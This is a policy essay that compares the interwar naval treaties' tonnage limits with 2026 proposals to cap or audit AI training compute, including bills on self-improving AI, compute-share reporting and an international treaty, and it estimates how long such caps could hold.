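The Japanese politicians who accepted the 1930 treaty suffered for it. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to overcome Admiral Kanji Katō, the chief of the naval staff, who insisted on a full 70 per cent in cruisers. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Katō's supporters then drove the treaty's defenders out of influential posts in the navy, as Dingman recounts for the U.S. Naval Institute.

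By 1934 these officers wanted a "common upper limit", meaning equality with Britain and America. The Washington treaty was easy to end. Any of its five parties could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. The 1930 totals also expired on 31 December 1936.

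The powers still held the conference they had promised in 1930, which opened in London in December 1935. Japan proposed abolishing battleships and carriers on the grounds that they were offensive weapons, and demanded parity in all other ship types. The British and Americans refused to change the ratios, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

A better-designed limit probably could not have kept Japan in the treaty system in 1934. A more generous cruiser total might have helped Hamaguchi in 1930, but by 1934 the dispute was about rank, and no tonnage figure could make Japan's navy both equal to the United States Navy and smaller than it. Dingman argues that years of negotiation had turned navies into "measuring sticks of safety and status". Hall draws a broader lesson from the breakdown, that a system of arms limits is vulnerable when it leaves out some countries and some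 technologies.

### From 14 inches to 16, and from 35,000 tons to 45,000

Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty on 25 March 1936. It set no totals, because any set of totals would have been another ranking, and limited each ship instead:

- Capital ships could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns.
- Cruisers could weigh up to 8,000 tons and carry 6.1-inch guns.
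- Submarines could weigh up to 2,000 tons.
- Nobody could build a capital ship of less than 17,500 tons.

The last rule showed that the negotiators had learned from the 1920s. Without it, a navy could have put 9-inch guns on a 12,000-ton hull and classified the ship as a battleship.

The treaty also replaced the old caps on total tonnage with a requirement to share information. Each government had to send the others its building programme early in every year, and the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel, so a rival could plan its response before the ship existed. This was a much weaker promise than a ceiling, but governments could still make it when they no longer trusted each other enough to accept a ceiling.

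The signatories expected some limits to fail and wrote into the treaty what would happen if they did. Britain had proposed the 14-inch limit because the Admiralty did not think a fast, well-protected ship with 16-inch guns would fit into 35,000 tons. The limit depended on all five Washington powers accepting it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit went back up to 16 inches. The United States had designed the turrets of its new *North Carolina* class to take either size, and it chose nine 16-inch guns instead of twelve 14-inch ones. Britain had laid down its first two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaties ended, and could not wait for new guns, so it was the only country to build ships to the 14-inch limit.

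The tonnage limit had a different mechanism for change, an escape clause. If a country outside the treaty built a ship over the limits, any signatory could exceed them too, after telling the others and consulting them on how to keep the increase small. Rumours of very large Japanese battleships reached London and Washington in 1937. In February 1938 the three signatory governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building beyond 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to say. They treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to invoke the clause, did so at the end of March, and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June.

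Japan had laid down *Yamato* the previous November. The ship weighed about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, so the new limit was some 19,000 tons too low to match it. The United States used the higher limit to build the *Iowa* class, laying down the first ship in June 1940. The clause let the signatories respond without abandoning the treaty, as its drafters intended, but they still had to respond without an accurate figure for the Japanese ship.

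### Who may change an AI threshold

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. The AI Act requires it to amend the figure of 10^25 operations when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers in the original law. The European Parliament or the member governments can block the act within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

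The Act says the thresholds should reflect the state of the art, but not whether they should fall as less compute is needed to build an equally dangerous model or rise as the largest training runs grow.

California's law is also ambiguous about whether its compute threshold should rise. The statute, as the California Department of Technology reprints it, requires the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier", which suggests a higher threshold as training runs grow. But according to the text in AGORA, the legislature also declared in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and could need another law.

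The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it when it makes its recommendations. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The first three considerations favour counting operations over testing what a model can do, since nobody can test a model before training it. The department said it would review only public comments that arrived before June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and six months before McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's models that year were below the threshold.

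The department can only recommend changes to the law, which the legislature has to make. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' objections. In the same round of changes, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the committee's later analysis (2025).

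Companies fairly objected to the original plan, because the attorney general enforces the law and would also have decided whom to enforce it against. But the replacement is slow, since an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. If training efficiency triples each year, the number would by then be out of date by a factor of three. Lawmakers need a two-thirds vote to make a bill take effect immediately.

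*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, had recommended a more flexible approach that would combine compute with other measures and allow the measure itself to be replaced, as well as the number. The department's yearly review could propose replacing the measure, but the statute focuses the review on three definitions that all start from a count of operations.

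### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's proposed line at 10^25 would move the number and keep everything else. Several other proposals would count something different.

| Proposal | What it would count | Who could check it | What it would leave uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal threshold of 10^25 | Operations used to train a model | The developer, unless Congress adds a checker | Computing at inference; training of a teacher model |
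| Federal "kill switch" bill | Company revenue; dollars of compute spent on a model | Accountants | Cheaply trained models; firms with little revenue |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A model's ability to do AI research | Federal evaluators | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| California's November recommendations | AI that designs its own successor | Independent testers and the state | Research in which people still take part |
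| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Share of compute spent on self-improvement | Independent evaluators | Smaller developers; growth in total compute |
| AI Futures Project plan | Chip-hours, sorted by purpose | An outside auditor | Research on computers that the company does not log |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the kill-switch bill in July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million from AI, and models that took more than $100 million of compute, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage.

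A dollar limit loosens as computing gets cheaper. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at a third of its peak speed, $100 million now buys about 6 × 10^25 operations. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the same amount will buy about 1.3 × 10^26 in two years.

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a longer list of company tests, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year of spending on AI research and more than 500 employees in AI work. It also includes the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, which a commission could adjust, and a separate requirement based on what the company's systems can do. Several measures together are harder to evade than one, but they give a company more definitions to dispute. Counting employees could also miss a dangerous laboratory if AI does much of its research.

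The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require direct tests for that possibility. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. Its pre-release tests would have to cover this ability, and its staff could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. Those figures may be more useful than the tests, because a laboratory learns from daily use how much AI speeds up its research.

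### Capping the share of compute spent on research

A threshold on one model's training misses the experiments that use most of a laboratory's computing. Lawmakers had another reason to look at research in the autumn of 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how evidence that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's own development raised fears of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor without help. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

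California's November recommendations would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, the Governor announced on the 18th. The announcement defines this as a model designing its own successor "without human input". That definition would be a weak basis for a cap, because a person at the company who simply approves every experiment an AI system proposes still provides some human input. A state that wanted to slow the research would need to count it whether or not a person took part.

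On 7 December California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill usually called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Safety Act). Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Companies could use only a limited share of their compute for recursive self-improvement, and would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the compute share and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

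It is less clear when the limits would start. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes powers that the office would gain only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. The office could then restrict the use of AI in research, set aside a percentage of compute for reducing risk, or delay internal use of new models. Unlike a standing cap, which applies before anyone has proved an emergency, these powers would depend on evidence held mostly by the companies. The monthly reports would supply at least some of that evidence, which is more than the treaty powers got from Japan in 1938.

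KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney instead wants a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium needs no percentage or quarterly review, but it still needs a line between AI that helps a researcher and AI that improves itself. That line would matter more than under a cap, because everything on the self-improving side would be illegal.

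The most detailed scheme for counting compute comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware, for how long and with which code or data. The log would link each job started by an AI agent to that agent. The company would then convert all the chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort them by purpose.

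Their example of a company before any slowdown divides up like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and training to improve capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first and third rows add up to 66 per cent. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown would cut that to 20 per cent and raise the share that serves customers to 51 per cent. Companies would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error. They would also describe about 30 projects, picked at random from those they had classed as having no effect on capabilities. An outside auditor would check the breakdown. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires, and moving later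 to financial filings or a law with real penalties.

Deciding which work counts as capabilities research is the hard part. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and admit that they cannot define the category precisely. They argue that the exact line does not matter as long as a company cannot make large capability gains through work classified as something else. That seems right, and it is why the random sample of projects is a good idea. An auditor can read 30 descriptions and judge whether any of the projects would help build a stronger model. Auditors would have less evidence where a company has promised customers not to record their conversations, because the log would contain only the amount of text.

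They think extra auditing could keep the error near 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities might be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it declared. The *Mogamis* exceeded their declared weight by about the same proportion.

Even with perfect sorting, a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research lets the amount grow with the company's total. A company with a million H100s could use 660,000 for capabilities research under a 66 per cent cap and 200,000 under a 20 per cent cap. At a third of peak speed, those 200,000 chips could still perform a training run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days. If the company then bought another 500,000 chips to serve customers, it could use 300,000 for capabilities research under the 20 per cent cap without breaking any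 rule. The emergency services office could bring the limit back to about 200,000 chips by cutting the share to about 13 per cent at its next review, provided that the reports included total compute as well as percentages. The Washington treaty avoided this problem for battleships by limiting tonnage directly.

The California bill would also apply to only five laboratories, which Becker did not name. A sixth company, or one in another country, could use all its chips for research. The naval treaties dealt with outsiders through the escalator clause, and a quarterly review could serve the same purpose if the office raised the caps when an outsider pulled ahead. To do that well, the office would need to know how much computing power the outsider was using for research, which the outsider would have no duty to report.

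## What the naval limits bought

The effect of a cap on weapons is the difference between what its parties would have built without it and what they did build. The ships built under the naval treaties are on record, but what the parties would have built otherwise is debatable, because the three main naval powers were already short of money before they met in Washington.

### Planned, allowed and finished

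In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, according to Hansard. Japan's navy wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, all less than eight years old. Britain ordered four battlecruisers in 1921. The three navies finished five of these 36 ships as designed.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capital ships planned | 16 | 4 | 16 |
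| Finished as designed | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Finished as aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Never finished | 11 | 4 | 12 |

Britain built *Nelson* and *Rodney* in place of the four battlecruisers it cancelled. Eight of the Japanese ships existed only as plans, and Hughes did not count them in the tonnage he asked Japan to give up.

The ships each navy kept, plus those it had under construction or on order, show the battle fleet it was heading for. The table uses the ship lists in Foreign Relations of the United States and the tonnages Hughes gave the conference.

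| Capital ships, in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| If each navy had finished the ships in hand | 1,118,650 | 752,450 | 556,620 |
| Share of the American total | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Under the treaty, with its exceptions | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Share of the American total | 100% | 106% | 57% |

The treaty left the three fleets 43 per cent smaller than they would have been and improved the position of the two weaker powers. Without a treaty, Japan could have done better only by also building the other eight ships of its planned eight-eight fleet. At 40,000 tons or more each, they would have brought its fleet to about 80 per cent of the American total. Admiral Tomosaburō Katō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, did not think the country could afford them. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022) quotes him as saying there was "no chance"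 of building the eight-eight fleet.

Hughes's total of 1.88 million tons overstates the treaty's effect, because about 800,000 tons of it were old ships. The American ones were 13 to 20 years old, according to the treaty's replacement schedule, reproduced on ibiblio. According to Hansard, Britain had scrapped 17 capital ships by April 1923, four months before the treaty took effect. It would surely have got rid of most of them without the treaty.

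The new ships are a fairer measure. The three navies made a real sacrifice in giving up 23 ships that they had begun or ordered, about 980,000 tons in all, including the four hulls that became carriers. TIME reported that 24 American ships, some old and some unfinished, had cost $197 million and brought in $2.3 million as scrap.

### The battleship holiday

From the last week of December 1922 to the last week of December 1932, none of the five signatories laid down a capital ship. The table lists the capital ships that the major navies laid down between the signing of the treaty and its expiry at the end of 1936.

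| Laid down | Ships | Navy | Declared tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1922 | *Nelson*, *Rodney* | Britain | about 33,500 |
| December 1932 | *Dunkerque* | France | 26,500 |
| October 1934 | *Littorio*, *Vittorio Veneto* | Italy | 35,000 |
| November 1934 | *Strasbourg* | France | 26,500 |
| May and June 1935 | *Gneisenau*, *Scharnhorst* | Germany | 26,000 |
| October 1935 | *Richelieu* | France | 35,000 |
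| July and November 1936 | *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | Germany | 35,000 |
| December 1936 | *Jean Bart* | France | 35,000 |

The United States and Japan do not appear in the table, and the treaty made explicit exceptions for Britain's two ships. Germany had not signed the treaty. The table omits Germany's three *Deutschlands*, laid down between 1929 and 1932, whose guns also made them capital ships by the treaty's definition.

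The replacement schedule would have let the United States start ten 35,000-ton battleships between 1931 and 1936. The London treaty of 1930 cancelled that right. The cancellation probably made no difference in the first two years, because President Hoover did not ask Congress for new warships of any kind. It may have mattered from 1933, when Roosevelt began to rebuild the fleet.

### Cruisers, carriers and submarines

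The next table lists the cruisers and carriers that the three largest navies laid down, or began converting from other ships, between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1936. The Japanese figures are too low because they are the ones Japan declared.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 27 ships, about 260,000 tons | 37 ships, about 315,000 tons | 22 ships, about 178,000 tons |
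| Carriers | 6 ships, 134,800 tons | 3 ships, about 67,000 tons | 5 ships, 81,000 tons |

This comes to a little over a million tons, slightly more than the new battleship tonnage the three navies gave up. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the navies laid down the million tons over fifteen years, during which they would also have laid down more battleships. They laid down about half the cruiser tonnage after the London treaty capped total cruiser tonnage in April 1930. While cruisers had no total limit, the three navies laid down roughly 360,000 tons of them, less than two-fifths of the battleship tonnage they had given up.

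Submarine building varied more. Hansard (1935) lists 58 Japanese submarines totaling 76,474 tons and 43 British submarines totaling 52,194 tons, including those under construction. Japan's ceiling of 52,700 tons applied only from the end of 1936. France, which had not ratified the London treaty, had 83 submarines totaling 78,869 tons. The United States laid down only 22 in the whole period, totaling about 34,000 tons.

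Some people at the time saw Japan's building of smaller ships as the start of a new naval race. *Naval Power*, a May 1924 report in Papers Past, counted 24 destroyers and 22 submarines that Japan had begun or ordered since the conference. Both figures were within Japan's 1920 plan, made before the treaty.

### Would tight budgets have done the same?

Britain, Japan and the United States all had good reasons to stop building battleships in 1921, even without a treaty. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by John H. Maurer of the US Naval War College in The National Interest, reports that the British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent that year and Japan's by more than 8 per cent. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and was taking almost a third of national spending. Congress had turned down President Wilson's request in 1919 to double the 1916 programme, and then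 cut funding for sailors below what the existing fleet needed.

But the yards were still building, and according to Hughes some American ships were 60 to 80 per cent complete. The battleship *Washington* was launched in September 1921, and the shipyard stopped work on her on 8 February 1922, two days after the delegates signed the treaty, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*. President Harding wanted to finish the six battlecruisers, and told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would "go to it".

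Britain is the best evidence that thrift alone would not have stopped the building. Major Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, notes that the Cabinet decided in August 1919 to stop all warship construction in progress. Two years later, with American and Japanese ships under construction, the same government, under Lloyd George, ordered four battlecruisers. Lloyd George wanted to save money but was unwilling to fall behind while others built. The treaty let all three navies stop at the same time. Without it, they would probably have finished fewer ships than they planned, and finished them late.

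Budgets restrained naval building after 1922 much more than treaty limits did, at least in the United States. No treaty limited the number of cruisers until 1930, yet according to the U.S. Naval Institute, Congress authorised 23 in those years and paid for only 13. By 1927, Hoffman reports, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. Congress would not match Japan in cruisers, so it probably would not have rushed to order new battleships without the treaty.

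This argument also has a limit, because Congress did respond when it thought rivals were getting ahead. It approved 15 more cruisers after the Geneva talks failed in 1927, and a run of new British and Japanese battleships might well have prompted a similar response.

The treaties could also keep a navy below its allowance. Hall explains in the last chapter of the thesis that Britain and America saw little point in building up to limits that the next conference might lower. The British Treasury used each approaching conference as an argument against new ships, and Britain cut its cruiser orders in 1927 and 1929, hoping others would do the same. Costlow writes that Congress also worried that a later agreement would require new ships to be scrapped. An American fleet below its ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the treaties had no effect on it.

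The limits expired at the end of 1936. Hansard gives the maximum each navy was allowed under the two treaties, and Papers Past's *Naval Building* reports what the US Navy Department counted seven months later.

| | Allowed, December 1936 | Counted, July 1937 | Share of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 1,151,450 tons | 1,216,398 tons | 106% |
| United States | 1,139,200 tons | 1,083,330 tons | 95% |
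| Japan | 714,120 tons | 745,604 tons | 104% |

These totals make the three navies look equally close to their limits, but they include worn-out ships, and the United States had a great many destroyers left over from the First World War. A U.S. Naval Institute article counted only ships young enough not to need replacing. Even with everything Congress was expected to fund by June 1939, these came to 69 per cent of the American allowance. Most of the gap was in battleships, which had grown old during the building holiday. Excluding battleships, the figure was 90 per cent, after five years of building under Roosevelt. The article concluded that the United States had had "no part in a naval race".

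What navies did as soon as the limits ended also indicates whether the limits were binding. Britain started two battleships the next day. Hall notes that Japan had timed many ships from its 1931 and 1934 programmes for completion in 1937. The United States did not start a new battleship until October 1937. By 1936 the caps were holding back Britain and Japan, but perhaps not yet the United States.

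Hall goes further and argues that after the first cuts the treaties had very little effect on Japan's strength, because Japan evaded them where it needed to. This claim is too strong for battleships. Japan cheated on the weight of its cruisers, but it did not start building any capital ships for fifteen years, although its navy had wanted sixteen new ones.

### What historians make of it

Michael Krepon calls the battleship holiday "a fiction" because competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines. Costlow, at the National Institute for Public Policy, agrees that the treaty mostly shifted the competition, and quotes the naval historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that Japan meant its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. So at least one navy did intend the kind of diversion Krepon describes. But the navies replaced well under half the lost tonnage with cruisers, even while total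 cruiser tonnage was unlimited, and no treaty cruiser could match a battleship. "Fiction" is a fair word for Hughes's claim that the treaty had ended naval competition altogether, but it describes the holiday itself poorly, since five navies started no battleships for a decade.

Maurer takes the more favourable view that the conference stopped a real three-way arms race, though he calls the result a truce. Hall credits the treaties mainly for their effect on relations between Britain and America. Britain could not have kept up with American shipbuilding, and the treaties let it accept equality, and eventually second place, without a quarrel. The years around the Geneva conference support this. Relations were at their worst when the two countries were arguing about cruisers, the class they had failed to limit, and improved after the London treaty settled the dispute. However, some of the bad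 feeling came from the failed conference itself, so these years are imperfect evidence.

The claim is much weaker for relations with Japan. Costlow reports that on the day Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, Kanji Katō, a senior naval officer who was not an ally of the navy minister, shouted that war with America had begun. Japan's defence policy had once listed the United States as a hypothetical enemy, but it then described war with the United States as inevitable. Those who wanted good relations stayed in charge in Tokyo for most of the 1920s, but the ratio gave their opponents a grievance.

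Several writers explain the treaty's results mainly by politics. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, argue that the treaty depended on voters who wanted lower spending and on British and Japanese fear of American shipbuilding, and that it failed when both weakened. The Depression turned Americans inward, and Japan's naval leaders decided that American industrial power mattered little if Washington would not use it. The political scientist Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), stresses the agreements on China and the Pacific that the powers made alongside the naval one. On this view, the later conferences failed because the powers bargained over ratios without addressing their political disputes. Costlow goes furthest and argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made.

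These accounts explain well why the treaty came in 1922 and ended when it did, but they do not show that the limits had no effect. The same governments, with the same voters and tight budgets, capped battleships but did not limit the number of cruisers. From 1923 to 1930 they started no battleships and dozens of cruisers, partly because many cruisers were worn out while the battleships were fairly new. But in 1921 the three navies had been spending heavily to replace battleships that were no older, so age cannot explain the whole difference.

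Costlow also contradicts himself when he says that the treaty merely recorded decisions already taken, and then that it discouraged Britain and America from rearming in the 1930s. Robert Kaufman, another political scientist, made a fuller case that the treaties did harm in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), arguing that they restrained the democracies more than Japan. Henry Stimson, who had negotiated the 1930 treaty, instead blamed Congress and the President in a memoir quoted by Arms Control Wonk. The American cruiser record before 1930 supports Stimson's view. Hoffman adds that the western navies would have been no bigger without the treaties, so the treaties cannot explain why the United States was unready in 1941.

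Hall, who gives the most careful overall verdict, considers the 1922 treaty genuine disarmament because it set battleship totals well below the existing fleets. The 1930 treaty only limited fleets, since Britain and America kept their smaller ships for four years at about the existing level, which was below the new ceilings. Hall still thinks it prevented a cruiser race that both countries were about to begin. He also credits the system with slowing technical change, noting that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one finished fifteen years earlier. Small budgets must have contributed to this. Aircraft, which the treaties did not limit, changed enormously over the same years.

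### Where a crude measure worked

Tonnage measured fighting power only roughly, but it gave governments figures they could plan around. The treaty's replacement calendar ran to 1942, so a finance minister in London or Tokyo could look up how many battleships the other side would have in 1930. All three treasuries saved money, although Hall says nobody can now calculate the savings on smaller ships.

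Hall gives a less obvious example, the Anglo-German agreement of 1935. It did not slow the German navy, but it gave Britain a figure for that navy's future size. Hall thinks this may have kept Britain from spending money it needed for aircraft on extra battleships. This is a guess, since Britain never had to make that choice, but it is plausible because the total was reliable even though the declared weights of German ships were false.

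Counting ships also made a serious breach hard to hide. Some navies lied about the weight of individual ships, but no signatory built an extra battleship in secret while the Washington limits lasted. Hoffman finds no sign that the heavier Japanese cruisers affected the outcome of any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to tactics, training and weapons.

The treaty steered money away from the ships that admirals valued most. According to Hoffman, the US Navy's General Board put battleship modernisation at the top of its budget requests after 1922 and new carriers at the bottom, and the British and Japanese navies had similar priorities. In 1934, once the Americans could plan for new battleships, they asked for seven battleships and one carrier. The powers had therefore limited the weapon that seemed most important in 1922 and pushed their rivalry towards ships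 that seemed to matter less. But the admirals had underestimated carriers. The Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 included the two converted capital ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

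## How long a training-compute cap could hold

Warship design changed slowly while the naval treaties lasted, so a ton of battleship kept most of its military value. With training compute, researchers find ways every year to get more out of each operation, so a cap on operations only delays a given AI ability. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the delay.

### The years a cap buys

Suppose a capability needs N operations with today's methods, and governments forbid any training run above C. The earlier formula for how quickly better methods cut the operations a result needs then gives the delay:

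years bought = ln(N ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

where g is again the efficiency gain per year. Take a capability that needs 10^28 operations, ten times David Sacks's figure for the leading models of late 2026, and a cap of 10^26. Methods have to improve a hundredfold. At g = 3 that takes 4.2 years. At g = 10, Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training, it takes 2. If the cap came with rules that slowed research to g = 1.5, it would take about 11.

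Lowering the cap tenfold adds 2.1 years at g = 3, whatever the original cap. Slowing research increases the time needed to close the whole gap between C and N.

Developers can also make up part of the gap without better training methods. The table counts longer reasoning as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, which was the central estimate for reasoning models, and distillation as equivalent to a threefold increase.

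| Years until the capability fits under the cap | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 4.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| With more computing per answer (10×) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| With distillation (3×) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| With both | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

These shortcuts save more time when research is slow. Longer reasoning saves a developer 2.1 years at g = 3 and 5.7 years at g = 1.5. On tasks where reasoning is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, the top of the measured range, the cap would cause no delay.

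The lower rows are pessimistic in two ways. Ho's tenfold figure already includes gains from reinforcement learning, so the g = 10 column partly double-counts the benefit of reasoning models. Distillation also needs a teacher stronger than the cap allows. If the cap binds everyone, the only such teachers are models trained before it took effect.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cap's effect only if somebody would otherwise build the model today. If the largest run is now F operations and runs grow by a factor of s each year, an uncapped developer would still need ln(N ÷ F) ÷ ln(s × g) years to get there. With F at 10^27, runs growing fivefold a year and g at 3, that is about ten months. In the first example, the cap therefore delays the model by about 3.3 years rather than 4.2.

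Nobody knows N either. If the dangerous ability needed 10^27 operations, the cap would hold for 2.1 years instead of 4.2, and if it needed 10^26, the cap would be useless from the first day.

Progress also comes in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the number of operations needed 7.2-fold. Another invention of that size would shorten the time a cap could hold by 1.8 years at g = 3, perhaps with little warning.

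The formula's largest omission is developers outside the cap. In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that developers short of hardware would trail the frontier by two to three years (CNAS 2024). Efficiency was then doubling every eight or nine months, so the formula gives a similar answer of 2.3 years for a tenfold shortage of compute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic now says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese developers have had access to some restricted chips, to published methods and to American models they could distil, so this smaller gap is not a clean test of the formula. It is still a reason to treat the formula's answers as upper limits whenever some developers are free to exceed the cap.

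### Proposals for an actual cap

Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, drafted the most complete treaty. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

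The proposed cap of 10^24 is one hundredth of California's threshold, and it would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows the scale at which danger begins, and because methods would keep improving before governments could agree on anything. With N at 10^28, the cap would hold for 8.4 years at g = 3 and 4 years at g = 10.

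The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at a third of their peak speed, 16 H100s could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 operations unnoticed in about three weeks, but they would need six years to reach the ban at 10^24, too long to be useful. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips are easier to track because very few factories make them.

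Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might give the United States about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years, they estimate, before the next country caught up. They want a global agreement that could run for decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but still be too short.

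The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the compute-logging scheme, has a July 2026 plan that would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing more openness on laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Over the roughly 13 years until then, methods would improve 1.6 million-fold at g = 3. To hold back a 10^28 capability for that long, governments would have to keep g no higher than about 1.4 with a cap of 10^26, or about 2 with a cap of 10^24.

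The group followed this in August with options that the American government could impose by itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four:

- A temporary pause, under which companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else.
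- A rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors to do the estimating.

They see the pause as a stopgap and would follow it with either the second or the third option. They prefer the risk ceiling in principle, though it needs the most preparation and an incompetent or malicious government could easily abuse it. The example figure of 1 per cent a month is not very strict, since it adds up to about 11 per cent a year.

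Under the second option, auditors would not have to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company would publish all the code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions, so it would give away any capabilities advance it tried to hide there.

Only the treaty limits the size of a single training run. The domestic options mostly act on g, by leaving companies less computing or weaker models for finding better methods. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to distil or steal. If that is right, a national slowdown could last somewhat longer than the present American lead.

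### Why the proposals restrict research

If a cap applied only to training runs, a company would still have the chips it had planned to use for larger runs. It would use some of them for experiments on better methods, so the cap could raise g. The 1922 limits on cruisers had the same problem, since they capped the size of each ship but not the total tonnage, which left navies free to build more cruisers.

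Scher and colleagues also worry that the chip limit would have to keep falling. If the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 chips, the limit would reach a single chip after two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

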